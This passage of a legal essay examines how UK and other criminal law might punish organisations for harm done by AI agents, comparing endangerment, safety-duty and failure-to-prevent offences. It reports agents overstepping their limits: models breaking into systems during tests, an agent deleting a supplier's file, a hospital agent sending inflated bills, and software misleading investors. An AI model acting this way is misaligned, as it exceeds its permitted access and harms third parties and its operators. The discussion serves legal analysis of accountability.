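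"Likely" is also ambiguous. If an agent has a 1% chance of causing harm on each task, harm is unlikely on any one task but almost certain over 1,000 tasks. A user who runs the agent once and a company that runs it all day might need different rules.

The 2021 committee accepted that neither draft sets out precisely enough what a careful person must do. Its fourth option would require whoever is closest to the system and has the resources to act to take all reasonably practicable measures to avoid harm. This seems the most promising of the four, because the duty could fall on the organisation that controls the system, and a prosecutor would not have to prove what any individual was thinking. The law would still have to define the duty for each kind of system.

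### Failing to prevent what software does

Another model is the UK's offence of failure to prevent fraud, which came into force on 1 September 2025. A large organisation is guilty if an employee or another person acting for it commits fraud to benefit the organisation or its clients. If a salesman lies to customers to increase his company's sales, for example, the prosecutor doesn't have to prove that any director knew. The company has a defence if it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or that it was reasonable to have none. The penalty is an unlimited fine.

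This offence would not cover the AI system that misled investors, because a person associated with the company must have committed the fraud, and software is not a person. The statute lists a company's "agent" as an associated person, but the word here means a legal representative.

Parliament could extend the model to software, so that a company would be guilty if a system it runs commits a listed harmful act, unless the company had reasonable procedures to prevent it. The list would be difficult to write. Fraud, for example, requires dishonesty, which separates liars from people who make honest mistakes. If the new offence covered every false statement by software, Air Canada would have been guilty of a crime because of what its chatbot said. The offence would work better for acts that a court can identify from outward facts, such as entering a computer without the owner's permission.

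The table compares the offences, leaving out legal personality because it is not an offence.

| Offence | Conduct punished | Fault required | Defence | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endangerment by reckless deployment | Exposing people to serious danger by deploying a poorly controlled system, even if no harm follows | Awareness of a substantial and unjustifiable risk | No separate defence, but the prosecutor must prove that the risk was unjustifiable | Mens rea |
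| Reckless or negligent release | Releasing a system that can cause cyber harm | Recklessness or negligence | None specified | Mens rea or negligence |
| Singapore's Offence A | Making, altering or using a program in a way that endangers life or safety | Knowledge, rashness or negligence | None specified | Mens rea or negligence |
| Singapore's Offence B | Not taking reasonable steps to prevent likely harm by a program in one's care | A knowing omission, perhaps without knowledge of the danger | Having taken reasonable steps | Mens rea, or close to negligence |
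| Workplace-style safety duty | Not taking reasonably practicable safety measures | No particular state of mind | Further measures were not reasonably practicable | Negligence |
| Failure to prevent harm by software | Running a system that does a listed harmful act | None | Reasonable procedures, which the company must prove | Strict liability in form, negligence in practice |

### The Law Commission's work since 2025

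The Law Commission has not proposed any of these offences. It made no recommendations in its 2025 paper, but said that a future project might consider civil or criminal liability for what AI does. Its *14th programme of Law Reform* (2025) then listed ten new projects, including product liability, automated decisions by public bodies and the defence of insanity, but not criminal liability for AI.

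The criminal law projects in the Law Commission's *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) cover contempt of court, appeals, evidence in sexual offence trials, and homicide. The homicide review could affect criminal liability for deaths caused by AI if it leads to changes in the law of gross negligence manslaughter.

The Commission has gone further in civil law. On 8 October 2026 it opened a consultation on strict liability for defective products, which closes on 14 January 2027. The Law Commission's *Product liability* page sets out provisional proposals to count software and AI systems as products and to compensate people for destroyed or corrupted data. The final report should follow in late 2027. The proposals might help a family whose agent erased the family's photographs, but probably not the supplier, because the regime is mainly for consumers.

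Some members of Parliament want faster action. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for an AI Bill, a new regulator and strong sanctions. The committee also complained that AI developers can too easily pass liability to the businesses that deploy their systems. A failure-to-prevent offence that applied only to deployers would make that problem worse.

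### Objections and possible safeguards

A duty to take "reasonable steps" is arguably too vague for criminal law when nobody agrees on how to control AI agents. The law could instead set specific safety duties, such as requiring companies that test agents' hacking abilities to check that the test environment is offline and to monitor the agents live. Anthropic's tests lacked both precautions. However, specific duties go out of date quickly, and a company might follow every rule while ignoring a new danger. A regulator that can update the rules would reduce this problem.

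Another objection is that these offences punish bad luck, since a careful company's agent might still do harm. The law should therefore allow a defence of due diligence, as Canadian law does for regulatory offences. The defence isn't perfect, because once harm has happened, the need for a missing precaution can look more obvious than it was.

Guilt can also depend on luck when companies are equally careless. Suppose 100 companies run agents without an approval step, and each has a 1-in-100 chance of destroying someone's data this year. On average, one of them will. Under a failure-to-prevent offence, only that company would be guilty, although the other 99 were just as careless. An endangerment offence that covered data would treat them all alike, but if they all knew of the risk, prosecutors would have 100 potential defendants and would have to choose among them.

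Junior staff might be the easiest people to convict. Offence A applies to anyone who uses a program, including a clerk who starts an agent on a manager's orders. Offence B has the same problem, because a person has a program in their care if they have lawful authority to use or stop it, and the clerk may have authority to do both.

The law could instead put the duty on the company and on the senior managers who decide what access an agent gets and how much to spend on checking it. An article on Mondaq, a site that publishes commentary by lawyers, suggests that American legislators could extend the rule in *Park* to executives whose companies use agents. In one example, a struggling hospital tells an agent to maximise the hospital's income without breaking the law, and the agent starts sending the government inflated bills. The hospital's staff were at most negligent, which is not enough to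 convict them of health care fraud.

But American courts limit punishment for other people's acts. In *State v. Hy-Vee* (2000), an Iowa appeals court reasoned that such punishment violates due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair treatment, unless the penalty is slight, the conviction carries no damaging stigma and the defendant was at least negligent. Senior managers should therefore be liable for their own neglect and not just because of their position.

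The most difficult objection is that companies may disclose less. Anthropic found its models' intrusions by reviewing its own test runs, and published the results. If those results could have led to a prosecution, its lawyers might have advised against the review. Legislators could make it a crime to conceal an incident, and stop prosecutors from using a promptly filed report as evidence of endangerment. They would also have to require monitoring, because a company can't report an intrusion it never discovers.

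### The importer under two of the offences

Suppose again that the importer is a company with 50 employees, and that its agent enters the supplier's system and deletes the order file. Under existing law, the importer is not guilty of a hacking offence, because nobody there intended the agent to enter it.

An endangerment offence modelled on the Code would not change this, because a lost order file doesn't put anyone in danger of death or serious injury. If the legislature extended the offence to computer data, liability would depend on what the importer's managers knew. Managers who had never thought about a break-in were not reckless. Those who restarted the agent after the earlier break-in knew there was roughly a 1-in-10 chance of another, and they would probably be guilty as soon as they started the task, even if the agent then worked perfectly.

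If the offence required a danger that the agent would destroy data, the relevant risk would be much lower. If one break-in in 20 destroys data, the risk is 1 in 200 per task, which a jury might not call substantial.

The existing failure-to-prevent offence wouldn't apply, because the agent did not commit fraud and the importer is not a large organisation. A large organisation meets at least two of three tests: more than 250 employees, more than £36 million in turnover and more than £18 million in assets. The table is based on a hypothetical new version of the offence, which would cover companies of any size whose software enters a computer without permission.

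| The importer's situation | Existing hacking offences | Endangerment, extended to data | Failure to prevent entry by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier break-in; approval setting off | Not guilty | Not guilty | Guilty, unless it proves that its precautions were reasonable without the setting |
| Earlier break-in; approval setting still off | Not guilty | Probably guilty | Guilty |
| Every sensible safeguard on | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty, if it can prove what it did |

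The importer in the first row would struggle to defend itself if a reasonable business would have known about such a simple setting. It could be convicted for the same oversight that would make it liable in negligence. A fine might be proportionate, but imprisoning a manager who never imagined the break-in would not be.
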